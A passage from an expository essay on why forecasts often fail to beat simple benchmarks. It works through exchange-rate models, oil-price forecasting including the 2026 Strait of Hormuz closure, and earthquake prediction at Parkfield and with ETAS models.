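The model with indicators allowed the average to shift but kept the carry-over fixed. In the worked case, this would be like knowing that the new average is 20 but still assuming that y moves halfway to its average each period. When y is at 12.5, the forecast would be 16.25. But with a carry-over of 0.75, y moves only a quarter of the way, to 14.375 on average. Correcting for one effect of a break can therefore still leave a large error, even long after the break.

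Castle and colleagues recommend checking whether the carry-over changed at each break and revising it if it did. This can improve forecasts markedly. They acknowledge that bad luck and overfitting may also have contributed to the failure for GDP. Their method needs enough data after the break to estimate the new carry-over, whereas an intercept correction can start after a single error.

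## Prices that already reflect their known causes: exchange rates and oil

If everyone in the umbrella trade expects a wet November, wholesalers buy extra stock in October, and the wholesale price rises in October. A forecaster who predicts a further rise in November because rain makes umbrellas more expensive counts the effect of the rain twice. Knowing exactly how rain affects the price and having an excellent weather forecast don't help if traders have already acted on the same knowledge.

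The best-known evidence comes from exchange rates, although part of it turns out to need a different explanation.

### Exchange-rate models given the right drivers

The major currencies began to float in 1973, and economists soon had models that related their values to a handful of national drivers. A currency should weaken, for example, if its country's money supply grows faster than other countries' do. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of these models against the no-change forecast. In simplified form, all three are versions of one equation:

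s = a₀ + a₁ × money + a₂ × income + a₃ × short-term interest rate + a₄ × expected inflation + a₅ × trade balance + u

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, u is everything else that moves it, and each driver measures the United States relative to the other country. The flexible-price model assumes that consumer prices adjust immediately and uses only money, income and interest rates. The sticky-price model assumes they adjust slowly and adds expected inflation. The third model also includes the trade balance.

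Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, the British pound and the Japanese yen, and its trade-weighted average rate against a group of currencies. They used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981. Starting in November 1976, they forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead, and re-estimated every model each month as new data arrived.

Meese and Rogoff made ex post forecasts. To forecast the exchange rate a year ahead, they gave each model the actual money supplies, incomes and interest rates of a year later, which no forecaster could have known at the time. They did this so that a defender of the models could not blame poor results on bad forecasts of the drivers. Even with this information, none of the three models had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast in the main comparison, for any exchange rate or horizon.

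The table shows the RMSE, roughly in per cent, for a variant of the test in which Meese and Rogoff replaced the money supplies with price levels because the demand for money had become erratic.

| Exchange rate | Months ahead | No change | Flexible-price | Sticky-price | Sticky-price with trade balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Dollar/mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
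| Dollar/yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Dollar/yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Dollar/pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

For the mark at twelve months, the best of the three models had an MSE 38% higher than the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast was also poor, typically missing the yen by 18% over a year. A few other variants beat it narrowly, but an improvement for one currency or horizon rarely held for another. Meese and Rogoff therefore concluded that the models were no better than assuming no change, which is a weaker claim than saying that exchange rates move at random.

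Since the models had the true driver values, errors in forecasting the drivers cannot explain the result. Estimation error could also have caused it, because the first forecasts rested on less than four years of data. *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), a companion study by Meese and Rogoff, took most of the coefficients from economic theory and research on the demand for money instead of estimating them. The models still failed at horizons of up to a year across a wide range of plausible values. The two main remaining explanations are that the relations had shifted during a decade with two oil shocks, or that the equations left out something important, such as what traders expected.

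The result held up in later studies. Meese and Rogoff found in *Was it Real?* (1985) that the models did "somewhat less badly" in the early 1980s. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, still saw no model that consistently beat the no-change forecast for the major currencies at horizons between a month and a year. The models had more success at horizons beyond two years, and also for the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars, which move with the world prices of the commodities those countries export. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, also calls the no-change forecast's advantage well known, but reviews newer methods whose proponents claim to have overcome it.

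### Why a price can be unpredictable when its causes are not

Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, argue that standard theory predicts this failure to forecast. People hold a currency partly for what they expect it to be worth later, so its price today depends on its expected price tomorrow:

price today = (1 − b) × fundamentals today + b × price expected next period

Fundamentals is the economists' name for the drivers of an asset's value, such as relative money supplies. The discount factor b, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. Tomorrow's price depends in the same way on the day after, and so on. Writing m(t) for fundamentals in period t, repeated substitution gives

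price today = (1 − b) × [m(t) + b × expected m(t+1) + b² × expected m(t+2) + …]

If b is 0.95 and a period is a quarter, only 5% of the weight falls on today's fundamentals and about 81% on those a year or more ahead. In one common exchange-rate model, b equals α/(1 + α), where α measures how strongly people's demand for money responds to the interest rate. An α of 19 gives a b of 0.95. Engel and West consider values of b close to one reasonable, but acknowledge that others may disagree.

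Now suppose that the fundamentals are fairly easy to forecast. On average, half of one quarter's growth carries over to the next:

growth this quarter = 0.5 × growth last quarter + news

Last quarter's growth then accounts for 0.5², or 25%, of the variance of this quarter's growth. How much of the price change does it account for?

Suppose fundamentals unexpectedly rise by 1%. Traders know that they will rise by a further 0.5% next quarter, then 0.25%, and so on, until they are 2% higher. Because traders act on this immediately, with b at 0.95 the price rises by 1.905% at once and by only another 0.095% later. After the news, only about 5% of the price's eventual rise is still to come, compared with half of the rise in fundamentals.

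For an autocorrelation φ, here 0.5, the general formula is

change in price = [φ(1 − b)/(1 − bφ)] × last quarter's growth + [1/(1 − bφ)] × news

With these numbers it becomes

change in price = 0.048 × last quarter's growth + 1.905 × news

If the news has a variance of 1, growth has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.333. The predictable part of the price change has a variance of 0.048² × 1.333, or about 0.003. The part due to news has a variance of 1.905², or about 3.63. The predictable share of the variance is 0.003/3.63, or about 0.08%.

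| Discount factor b | Share of the variance of price changes that last quarter's growth predicts | Correlation with last quarter's growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 7.7% | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.33% | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.08% | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.003% | 0.006 |

With b at 0.95, a researcher would need about 4,800 quarters of data, or 1,200 years, for the correlation to reach twice its standard error. The price in this example depends only on the fundamentals, yet a forecaster who knows their values up to today can hardly improve on the no-change forecast.

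The argument holds only if changes in the fundamentals last. If they faded within a few quarters, today's price would sometimes be visibly too high or too low compared with fundamentals further in the future. Engel and West calculate that the correlations remain very small even if the fundamentals slowly return to a fixed average, as long as they close no more than 10% of the gap each quarter.

A price that reflects expected fundamentals should also help to predict them. Engel and West tested this with quarterly data from 1974 to 2001 on the dollar's exchange rates against the currencies of the other six G7 countries. They paired each exchange rate with six measures of fundamentals, which gave 36 pairs. Past changes in the exchange rate helped to predict the fundamentals in nine pairs at the 5% significance level. Past changes in the fundamentals helped to predict the exchange rate in only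 one pair, fewer than the two or so expected by chance.

This fits the theory, but Engel and West make only modest claims about it. A weaker currency raises import prices with a delay, so the exchange rate could predict inflation even if traders had no foresight. The contrast between the two directions also disappears from 1990 on, when fundamentals helped to predict the exchange rate in nine of the 36 pairs, perhaps partly because European governments were trying to stabilise their currencies. Engel and West also concede that unobserved influences that follow a random walk could make exchange rates behave the same way.

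### What the discounting argument leaves unexplained

The worked example explains why forecasts based only on past data do badly, but Meese and Rogoff's models also used the drivers' actual values for the period being forecast. In the example, someone who had the actual fundamentals for this quarter and last could work out the news and account for 100% of the change in the price, yet the real models did no better than assuming no change.

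Rogoff objects that discounting, Engel and West's explanation, may account for why fundamentals are of little use in predicting exchange rates, but not for why a model fits badly when it has the fundamentals' actual values. He argues that the bad fit must come from unstable coefficients, a wrong equation or something similar.

One possible reply is that traders respond to news about fundamentals years ahead. If a central bank announces in March that it will let the money supply grow faster next year, the currency falls in March, before the money supply has changed. A model cannot explain that fall from March's actual money supply alone. But the models Meese and Rogoff tested also contain interest rates, and Rogoff points out that the gap between two countries' interest rates already reflects what traders expect of the currency, so a good model of this kind should have captured at least some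 of the news.

Engel, Mark and West (2008), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, object to the test itself, because a change in how the equation is written can make the fit with actual values arbitrarily better or worse. Rogoff illustrates the point with an exchange rate s that equals a driver x plus an error u. The same relation holds if we write

s = (2/3) × s + (1/3) × (x + u)

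A forecaster who receives the actual values of every term on the right-hand side except u now makes errors only a third as large. The improvement is spurious, because the right-hand side already contains two-thirds of the exchange rate being forecast. Rogoff calls this a pitfall that most studies avoid, which seems fair. Meese and Rogoff's equations did not have the exchange rate on both sides, so this cannot account for their result.

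### A model that now fits

The evidence on how well exchange rate models fit has since changed. Engel and Wu (2025), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, estimated an equation for monthly changes in the dollar's exchange rate from January 1999 to August 2023. Much like the older models, it includes real interest rates and inflation in both countries, the US trade balance and the previous month's real exchange rate. It also includes measures of global financial risk and of demand for safe, easily sold US government bonds. Investors buy dollars in a crisis, so a rise in either measure should strengthen the dollar.

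| Dollar against | Share of monthly variance explained, 1973–1998 | Share explained, 1999–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar | 5% | 38% |
| Canadian dollar | 14% | 37% |
| Norwegian krone | 5% | 32% |
| Mark, later euro | 8% | 27% |
| Swedish krona | 8% | 27% |
| Pound | 10% | 24% |
| New Zealand dollar | 5% | 24% |

The equation for the earlier period omits the measure of demand for US bonds because no early data exist, but this is unlikely to explain the contrast. In the earlier decades many coefficients were insignificant or had the wrong sign. Engel and Wu attribute the change to central banks. Once traders believe that a central bank will fight inflation, high inflation leads them to expect higher interest rates, and the currency strengthens. Before the 1990s that belief was weaker, and self-fulfilling expectations could move exchange rates. If this is right, the older models failed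 partly because of a structural break in the relation between drivers and exchange rates.

The model does not work for every currency. It explains only 8% of the variance for the yen and 11% for the Swiss franc, and some of the coefficients have the wrong sign. Japan and Switzerland both had long spells of falling prices, and investors treat their currencies, like the dollar, as a refuge in a crisis.

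Engel and Wu also repeated Meese and Rogoff's test, estimating the equation on the previous 20 years of data and applying it to the next month with the drivers' actual values. In the 1990s the equation did not beat the no-change forecast, except for the Canadian dollar. By 2023 it had done so for all seven currencies, and leaving out the 2008–2009 financial crisis did not reverse the result. Their statistical test allows for noise in the model's estimated coefficients, so a model can pass it without having a smaller MSE than the no-change forecast.

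This overturns the view that exchange rates have little to do with the economy, at least for these currencies in this century, but it doesn't overturn the finding that they are hard to forecast. Engel and Wu note that the Meese and Rogoff test, often called a forecasting test, measures only how well a model fits data not used to estimate it.

In the equation for the euro, a rise of one percentage point in the US real interest rate goes with a 2.3% stronger dollar in the same month. A forecaster could profit from that only by predicting next month's interest rate better than government bond traders do. Four of the eight drivers are monthly changes in interest rates, risk or the demand for US bonds, all of which respond to news as quickly as the exchange rate does. Inflation and the trade balance move more slowly, and last month's real exchange rate is known in advance, but forecasting from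 those variables alone would be a much harder test.

### How storage brings future news into today's oil price

The price of oil, like that of a currency, depends on expectations, because traders can store oil and sell it later. Suppose oil costs $80 a barrel and traders learn that a large field will close in three months, which would push the price to $90. Storing a barrel for three months costs $2, including interest on the money tied up, so a trader who buys now and sells then expects to make $8 a barrel. As traders buy, today's price rises, and the oil they store will lower the later price. Buying stops being profitable when the gap between the two prices shrinks to the cost of storage, with oil at, say, $86 today and $88 in three months. The price has then risen $6 on the news, and only a $2 rise remains.

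People who expect an oil shortage but own no storage tanks can still act on their information by buying futures contracts. Their buying raises the futures price, which makes it profitable for tank owners to buy oil and store it.

Storage ties today's oil price less closely to the expected price when traders expect a fall. If they expect a new field to open in three months, owners of stored oil will sell it now, which lowers today's price. But once they have sold what they can spare, buyers can't get the new field's oil until it opens. Today's price can then stay well above the expected one, and a forecaster may correctly predict a fall.

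Refiners also value oil in their own tanks because running out would stop production. Economists call this benefit the convenience yield, and it enters the relation between the two prices:

futures price = today's price + interest and storage costs − convenience yield

If oil costs $100 today, interest and storage add $3, and refiners would give up $10 for the security of having oil at hand, the futures price is $93. In *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?*, Alquist and Kilian (2010) use a theoretical model to show that when buyers fear a shortage, they build up stocks as a precaution. The current price then jumps and gradually declines, while the futures price falls relative to it. So a low futures price, which looks like a forecast of plentiful oil, can instead reflect fear of a shortage.

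### The dispute over forecasting oil prices

Central banks commonly use futures prices to forecast the price of oil, as the ECB does in its inflation forecasts. Alquist and Kilian tested this practice on data from January 1991 to February 2007. The no-change forecast had a lower mean squared error than the futures price at horizons of one, six, nine and twelve months. Futures did slightly better at three months, but the difference was not statistically significant.

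Where the futures forecast did worse, the difference was not significant either, so it was not clearly the worse forecast. One month ahead, for example, its MSE was 2% higher. The futures price correctly predicted the direction of the next month's change only 44% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Alquist and Kilian attribute the extra error to the way the futures price swings around today's price as the convenience yield changes. They also advise against using the prices of contracts for delivery more than a year ahead, because few people trade them.

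*Forecasting the Price of Oil* (Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson, 2011) compared many more methods. Futures prices were modestly more accurate than a no-change forecast at twelve months, but small changes in the sample could affect this result, and at horizons of several years futures were clearly less accurate. Among the expert surveys, only the forecast of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, beat the no-change forecast one quarter ahead, and none beat it significantly at one year.

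Recent changes in the prices of industrial raw materials other than oil were more successful predictors, cutting the MSE by as much as 22% at three months. This is probably because these prices rise with world industrial activity, which also raises demand for oil. At horizons of several years, raising today's price by the expected rate of inflation was much more accurate than the no-change forecast. With oil at $80 and expected inflation of 2.5% a year, this method forecasts a price of $90.50 after five years. Inflation is a driver that does help, but forecasters can predict it reasonably well, and it affects the prices of all goods.

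Many researchers forecast the real price of oil, which is adjusted for inflation. Alquist and colleagues found that models of the world oil market could predict this price substantially better than the no-change forecast over the next few months, although the gains shrank at longer horizons. Beyond a year or two, the no-change forecast was generally the most accurate.

Baumeister and Kilian (2012), in *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, strengthened the case for market models, which predict the price from past movements in world oil production, economic activity, oil stocks and the price itself. They used only the data available to a forecaster at the time, before later revisions, and found MSE reductions of up to 25%. They later reported reductions of up to 12% from combining several forecasts, and these combinations beat the no-change forecast at horizons of up to 18 months.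 A 25% lower MSE means an RMSE about 13% lower. That would be valuable to an airline, and it seems to contradict the idea that the oil price already reflects known supply and demand.

### A benchmark that was too easy to beat

The apparent success depended partly on which price the no-change forecast repeated. These studies forecast the average price over a month and usually used the previous month's average as the no-change forecast. But a forecaster at the end of a month also knows the latest daily price. Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, argued that much of the apparent gain came from using the monthly average as the benchmark.

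The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a price that moves completely at random. Suppose a month has 21 trading days and the daily changes are independent, each with a variance of 1. Last month's average is mostly out of date, because it reflects prices from about ten trading days earlier. Repeating the last daily price removes that part of the error:

| Months ahead | MSE when repeating last month's average | MSE when repeating the last daily price | Reduction |
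|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 46% |
| 3 | 56.0 | 49.5 | 12% |
| 6 | 119.0 | 112.5 | 5% |
| 12 | 245.0 | 238.5 | 3% |

Nobody can predict the daily changes in this example, yet a forecaster can cut the MSE by 46% one month ahead by using the latest daily price as the forecast. A model that cuts it by 25% at that horizon would be less accurate than the latest daily price. Market models can capture some of the same improvement, because changes in monthly averages tend to continue in the same direction even when daily changes do not. The improvement also shrinks at longer horizons, as the market models' gains did.

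Three months ahead, the better benchmark accounts for a reduction of 12%, so a model that achieved 25% would still have beaten it. The same criticism does not apply to the earlier finding by Alquist and Kilian, because they compared futures with end-of-month spot prices. The dispute continued in 2025 with a further reappraisal of oil price forecasts by Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden.

The statistician Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging makes a random series look predictable. Meese and Rogoff, who cite his paper, therefore used exchange rates for the mark, pound and yen from a single day each month.

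Engel and Wu use monthly average exchange rates, which matters little for explaining the rates but much more for forecasting them. Using the drivers' actual values, their equation explains between 24% and 38% of the variance of monthly changes for the seven currencies. If daily exchange rates move roughly at random, using the last daily rate would remove about 46% of the squared error in forecasting next month's average. Someone who needs that average for a budget would then get a better forecast from the latest rate than from the model, even if they knew next month's interest rates, inflation and trade balance.

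### The oil price in 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 was a severe test for any forecast based on supply and demand. Each month the EIA publishes a *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, which estimates how much oil the world will produce and consume and what this means for stocks and prices. Its forecasts for the average price of Brent, the North Sea oil that serves as an international reference, changed as follows:

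| Outlook published in 2026 | Forecast of the average Brent price for 2026 |
|---|---|
| January | $55.87 |
| March | $78.84 |
| April | $96 |
| July | $82 |
| August | $87 |

In January the agency expected production to exceed consumption, which would have lowered the price. By March the strait had closed, and the agency had raised its price forecast by 41%. The causal reasoning was sound. Drivers and airlines cannot quickly do without the oil that normally passes through the strait, so a closure has to raise the price.

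Knowing this in January would not have improved the forecast much, because the forecaster also needed to know that the strait was about to close. Suppose an analyst had given a closure a 5% chance and had estimated, correctly, that it would add $30 to the year's average price. The best forecast would then have been only $1.50 higher (0.05 × $30), at $57.37, which was still almost $30 below the figure the agency reached in August. Traders who understood the effect of a closure just as well had the same problem, and the futures prices behind the ECB's December forecast were also far too low.

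After the closure, the main unknown was when the strait would reopen. If, for illustration, oil cost $65 a barrel with the strait open and $115 with it closed, each month of closure would add about $4.17 to the average price for the year. Even a forecaster who knew both prices exactly would have to cut the annual forecast by $14, as the EIA did between April and July, if they came to expect a closure a little over three months shorter. The real revisions may also reflect changes in demand or in production elsewhere, but errors about the duration alone could have produced swings of this size.

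The revisions were larger than they look because the forecast was an average for the whole year. Half of the year's prices were already known when the July outlook came out, so raising the annual average by $5 in August meant raising the forecast for the second half by about $10. The known prices also make late forecasts of an annual average look accurate, since by August only five months remained to be predicted.

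Models of supply and demand can't predict when a war will begin or a shipping lane will reopen, but they can be used to estimate what oil would cost if, for example, the strait stayed closed until October. Alquist and colleagues recommend statistical models for forecasting the price. They recommend structural models, which are meant to separate the causes of price changes, for showing how the forecast would differ under a given scenario, such as a world boom or higher American oil production. An airline could use such scenarios to decide how much fuel to buy in advance, even without knowing which one would come true.

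## Earthquakes: a known mechanism whose present state cannot be observed

Much of the information missing from earthquake forecasts already exists. Some fault is close to breaking today, but it lies kilometres underground and nobody can measure how close it is. By contrast, nobody could have measured in January 2026 how long the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed, because the war had not begun.

### How a fault loads and breaks

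The Earth's outer shell consists of plates that move past each other by a few centimetres a year. Friction holds the fault between two plates in place while the rock further away keeps moving, so the rock near the fault bends and the stress on the fault rises. When the stress exceeds the fault's strength, the two sides slip within seconds or minutes, and the stress starts to build again.

Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, describe this process on the San Andreas fault near Parkfield in central California. Deep underground, the plates slide past each other steadily at about 3.5 cm a year. A patch higher up, about 25 km long and 5 km wide, is stuck, and the slipping parts of the fault around it keep adding stress to it.

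To forecast when the patch will break, a seismologist would need to know the stress and the strength along it very precisely. Strength depends on the type of rock, the shape of the fault and the pressure of underground fluids. Bakun and Lindh assume that the patch falls behind the plates by 2.8 cm a year and catches up by 60 cm in each earthquake, which implies about 21 years between earthquakes. A forecaster who was wrong by 10 cm about how far the plates must still move before the patch breaks would be wrong about the date by 3.6 years. To name the right day, they would have to know that distance to within 0.08 mm.

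Even someone who knew a rupture was about to start would not know how large it would become. A rupture begins on a small part of a fault, and whether it stops there or continues for hundreds of kilometres depends on the stress and strength of the rock ahead. Earthquakes typically become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude (the Gutenberg–Richter law), so of 10,000 earthquakes that reach magnitude 4, about one reaches magnitude 8. At Parkfield, Bakun and Lindh thought the next magnitude-6 earthquake might break through a step in the fault, rupture about 90 km and reach magnitude 6.5 to 7.

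### Counting past earthquakes in Chile

In *Forecasts are not enough*, the researcher Ege Erdil uses earthquakes to distinguish understanding a system from forecasting it. To forecast when Chile will next have an earthquake above magnitude 8, Erdil would count those in the past 100 years and use the base rate. A forecaster would do much worse with detailed knowledge of how earthquakes happen and how the plates are arranged, but without the dates of past earthquakes in the region.

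Erdil pictures the Earth as moving at random between a huge number of states, and an earthquake happens in some of them. Counting past earthquakes directly estimates how often the Earth is in those states. An expert has to work out this frequency from the connections between states, and overlooking one connection can change the answer dramatically.

If earthquakes occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is

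chance = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

Suppose a catalogue lists ten such earthquakes in 100 years, which is roughly Chile's record. The rate is 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one is 9.5% in the next year, 39% in five years and 63% in ten. A count of ten has a standard error of about three, so the true rate could easily be 0.07 or 0.13, which would put the ten-year chance at 50% or 73%.

This comparison between two forecasters is rather unfair to seismologists, who in practice also know the dates of past earthquakes. Erdil grants that they are also the people to ask about making earthquakes rarer. But knowing the mechanism improves a forecast only if it adds information that the dates don't provide.

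Knowing the mechanism might help predict when an earthquake will happen. The formula leaves out the time since the last earthquake, but if stress builds up steadily, a fault should be unlikely to slip again soon after an earthquake and become more likely to slip as time passes. Seismologists publicly tested this idea at Parkfield.

### The Parkfield prediction

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a mean of 21.9. Bakun and Lindh noticed that only the 1934 earthquake did not fit the pattern, since the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are about twice the mean gap.

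They therefore assumed that the fault fails whenever the stress reaches a fixed limit. A nearby shock might occasionally trigger an earthquake early, as may have happened in 1934, but an earthquake could never come late. A straight line fitted to the other dates put the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years either side. They concluded that it should happen before 1993.

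The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel of American experts, approved the forecast in 1985. It was the first earthquake prediction the council had approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*. Researchers surrounded the fault with instruments, including a laser that could detect a 1 mm change over several kilometres.

The predicted earthquake did not occur within the window. A magnitude 6 earthquake came in 2004, 38 years after the last. The Californian seismic network CISN reports that it ruptured from southeast to northwest, whereas the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966 ruptured in the opposite direction. A foreshock of about magnitude 5 preceded both the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes by 17 minutes, but there was none in 2004. The instruments recorded no obvious warning signs either, and Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues concluded in *Implications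 for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

The base rate would have given a better forecast. One earthquake every 21.9 years implies a chance of about 31% over the eight years to the end of 1992, compared with the 95% that Bakun and Lindh stated. No earthquake came, so the squared error is 0.09 for the base rate and 0.90 for their forecast. A single forecast proves little, but their window was also much narrower than the past gaps between earthquakes justified. The five gaps have a standard deviation of about seven years, so an ordinary 95% range that used all of them, including the early earthquake of 1934, would have run from about 1966 to 2010. Bakun and Lindh were overconfident because they assumed that the fault could not be late. By 2004 it had fallen behind the plates by about 106 cm, at the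 assumed rate, instead of 60 cm.

### Whether faults repeat themselves

Bakun and Lindh thought that Parkfield produced characteristic earthquakes, which repeat on the same stretch of fault with the same magnitude and rupture length. They had good evidence that the earthquakes were similar, because seismograms from three continents suggested that the shocks of 1922, 1934 and 1966 were equal in size, within an error of 10 to 20%.

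Similar earthquakes need not come at regular intervals, however. The fault at Parkfield slipped by about the same amount in 1922 and 1934, but the next earthquakes came 12 and 32 years later. Bakun and Lindh themselves therefore rejected, for Parkfield, the popular theory that a fault takes longer to reload after a larger slip.

Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the one predicted, and that it was also to be expected under a simple null hypothesis without characteristic earthquakes. The earthquake had the predicted magnitude and struck near the predicted place, but anyone could have named both from the list of past earthquakes.

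The time just after a large earthquake is the safest if faults rupture on a regular schedule, but the most dangerous if earthquakes mostly trigger one another. The evidence is overwhelming that triggering dominates in the following days and weeks, and the most successful forecasting models rely on it.

### Forecasting from earlier earthquakes

The standard model is ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence. Agencies in California, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland have adopted it for their forecasts, as Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, report. Like a disease model, it lets every earthquake "infect" others, which can infect more in turn. In a simplified form that leaves out location, the expected number of earthquakes per day is

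rate = background rate + sum over past earthquakes of K × 10^(m − 4) / (days since that earthquake)

Here m is the past earthquake's magnitude, 4 is the smallest magnitude the forecast covers, and K sets the overall number of aftershocks. Each extra unit of magnitude brings ten times as many aftershocks, and their rate is inversely proportional to the time since the earthquake. The full model estimates both patterns from data, corrects the formula for the first moments after an earthquake, and makes aftershocks thin out with distance from it.

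In an invented region with a background rate of 0.01 earthquakes a day and a K of 0.02, a magnitude-7 earthquake strikes, and one of magnitude 6 follows ten days later.

| Source of earthquakes on day 11 | Calculation | Expected number that day |
|---|---|---|
| Background | | 0.01 |
| Magnitude 7, eleven days ago | 0.02 × 1,000 / 11 | 1.82 |
| Magnitude 6, one day ago | 0.02 × 100 / 1 | 2.00 |
| Total | | 3.83 |

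By the Gutenberg–Richter law, one in a hundred of these will reach magnitude 6, so the chance of such an earthquake that day is about 3.8%. It would be 0.01% from the background rate alone. The chance is almost 400 times higher, but it is still 96% likely that no such earthquake will happen. To allow for aftershocks of aftershocks, forecasters simulate the coming day thousands of times and count the outcomes.

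ETAS reflects a causal process, because earthquakes do trigger others. But it forecasts future earthquakes from past ones, and needs no measurement of stress or strength. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) counts it as a limitation that ETAS does not monitor the state of the fault. The model also has several known errors. In ETAS an earthquake can only make others more likely, but a real one also relieves stress in some places. Standard versions spread aftershocks in a circle, while real ones tend to line up along the fault.

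### Forecasting from computed stress

A stress-based model tries to do better by calculating what an earthquake did to the faults around it. Seismologists first estimate how far each part of the fault slipped, using seismograms and measurements of ground movement. From this they compute the change in Coulomb stress, which measures how much closer to slipping a neighbouring fault has moved:

Coulomb stress change = change in sideways stress + friction × reduction in clamping stress

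If the sideways stress on a fault rises by 0.10 megapascals (MPa), the clamping falls by 0.05 MPa and the friction coefficient is 0.4, the combined stress change is 0.12 MPa. A law of friction from laboratory experiments converts this into a rate of earthquakes. In the law's usual form, the rate at first jumps by a factor of exp(stress change / A), where A describes how the fault responds. If A is 0.04 MPa, the rate rises 20-fold. Small errors in the stress change cause large errors in this forecast, because the rate would rise 55-fold if the true change were 0.16 MPa and only sevenfold if it were 0.08 MPa.

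Such errors are hard to avoid, because different slip patterns can fit the same recordings and nobody knows the direction of every small fault nearby. The calculation also gives only the *change* in stress, and how close each fault was to failure beforehand remains unknown.

In *Spatial clustering of aftershocks impacts the performance of physics‐based earthquake forecasting models* (2021), Hardebeck simulated aftershocks from a known physical model and, in some simulations, let background conditions vary from place to place. The more these hidden variations clustered the aftershocks, the worse the true physical model did relative to ETAS. Real aftershocks seem clustered enough for ETAS to match or beat the stress-based models.

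Suppose an earthquake raises the stress equally in two valleys, but high fluid pressure has already weakened the faults in one of them. The stress calculation predicts equal numbers of aftershocks in both. If nine aftershocks occur in the weak valley on the first day and one in the other, ETAS moves most of the next day's forecast to the weak valley. This requires no measurement of the fluid pressure, because the aftershock counts already reflect its effect.

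Attempts to measure that state directly have had little success so far. *Physical Properties of the Crust Influence Aftershock Locations* (Hardebeck, 2023) found that many properties expected to matter, including temperature and rock composition, correlated poorly or not at all with the density of aftershocks. These properties may matter less than expected, or the estimates at such depths may be too imprecise to show their effect.

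### The Canterbury earthquakes

An international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, compares forecasting models under common rules. It usually scores them by information gain per earthquake. This is the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that two models gave to what happened, averaged over the earthquakes. A gain of 1 means that one model gave the earthquakes about 2.7 times the probability that the other did, on average, after a penalty for predicting too many overall.

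Stress-based models performed worse than statistical ones in an early test on the aftershocks of the 1992 earthquake at Landers, California. *The forecasting skill of physics-based seismicity models* (Cattania, Werner and colleagues, 2018) tested newer stress-based models on the sequence that began in Canterbury, New Zealand, in September 2010 and included the damaging Christchurch earthquake of February 2011. The test covered 394 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, with forecasts for periods of a day, a month and a year.

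With the best data, the newer stress-based models performed about as well as plain ETAS, and better over the longer periods. In an earlier study of the same sequence, an older type of stress model scored 2 to 3 units of information gain per earthquake below STEP, another statistical aftershock model, which corresponds to assigning the earthquakes probabilities 7 to 20 times lower. Much of the improvement probably came from calculating stress on a finer grid and allowing for uncertainty about the direction of nearby faults.

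Cattania and colleagues added stress changes to two statistical models, STEP and ETAS. STEP became very slightly worse. ETAS improved, but it improved just as much when they added only the position of the fault that had slipped, so the useful information was mainly where the fault ran.

This information also became available late. In a test limited to data that existed at the time, there were no slip estimates for the first ten days, so both improved versions of ETAS reverted to the plain one. Those ten days dominated the score, so the advantage disappeared. The good result with the best data was partly ex post, like a sales forecast that uses the actual weather.

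### Experiments in Italy and California

*Prospective CSEP evaluation* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) reports a prospective experiment, in which modellers submitted their models before the earthquakes happened. The experiment began in Italy in 2009 and tested next-day models on 97 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more over five years. It compared them with Italy's national hazard model, whose rates do not change from day to day.

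| Next-day model | Forecast number ÷ observed number | Information gain per earthquake over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ETAS | 1.14 | 2.99 |
| STEP, Italian settings | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| STEP, global settings | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Another version of ETAS, with a software error | 342 | −333 |

ETAS made the average earthquake about 20 times as likely as the benchmark did. Much of the gain came during a sequence in the Emilia region in 2012, when the forecasts could follow the aftershocks from day to day. (The last row is a reminder that an experiment also tests the programming.)

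Knowledge of faults was more useful for five-year forecasts that could not be updated. The score is the average log-likelihood per earthquake, and values closer to zero are better.

| Five-year model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mapped faults with recurrence times, plus historical earthquakes | −8.24 |
| National hazard model, adjusted for aftershocks | −9.07 |
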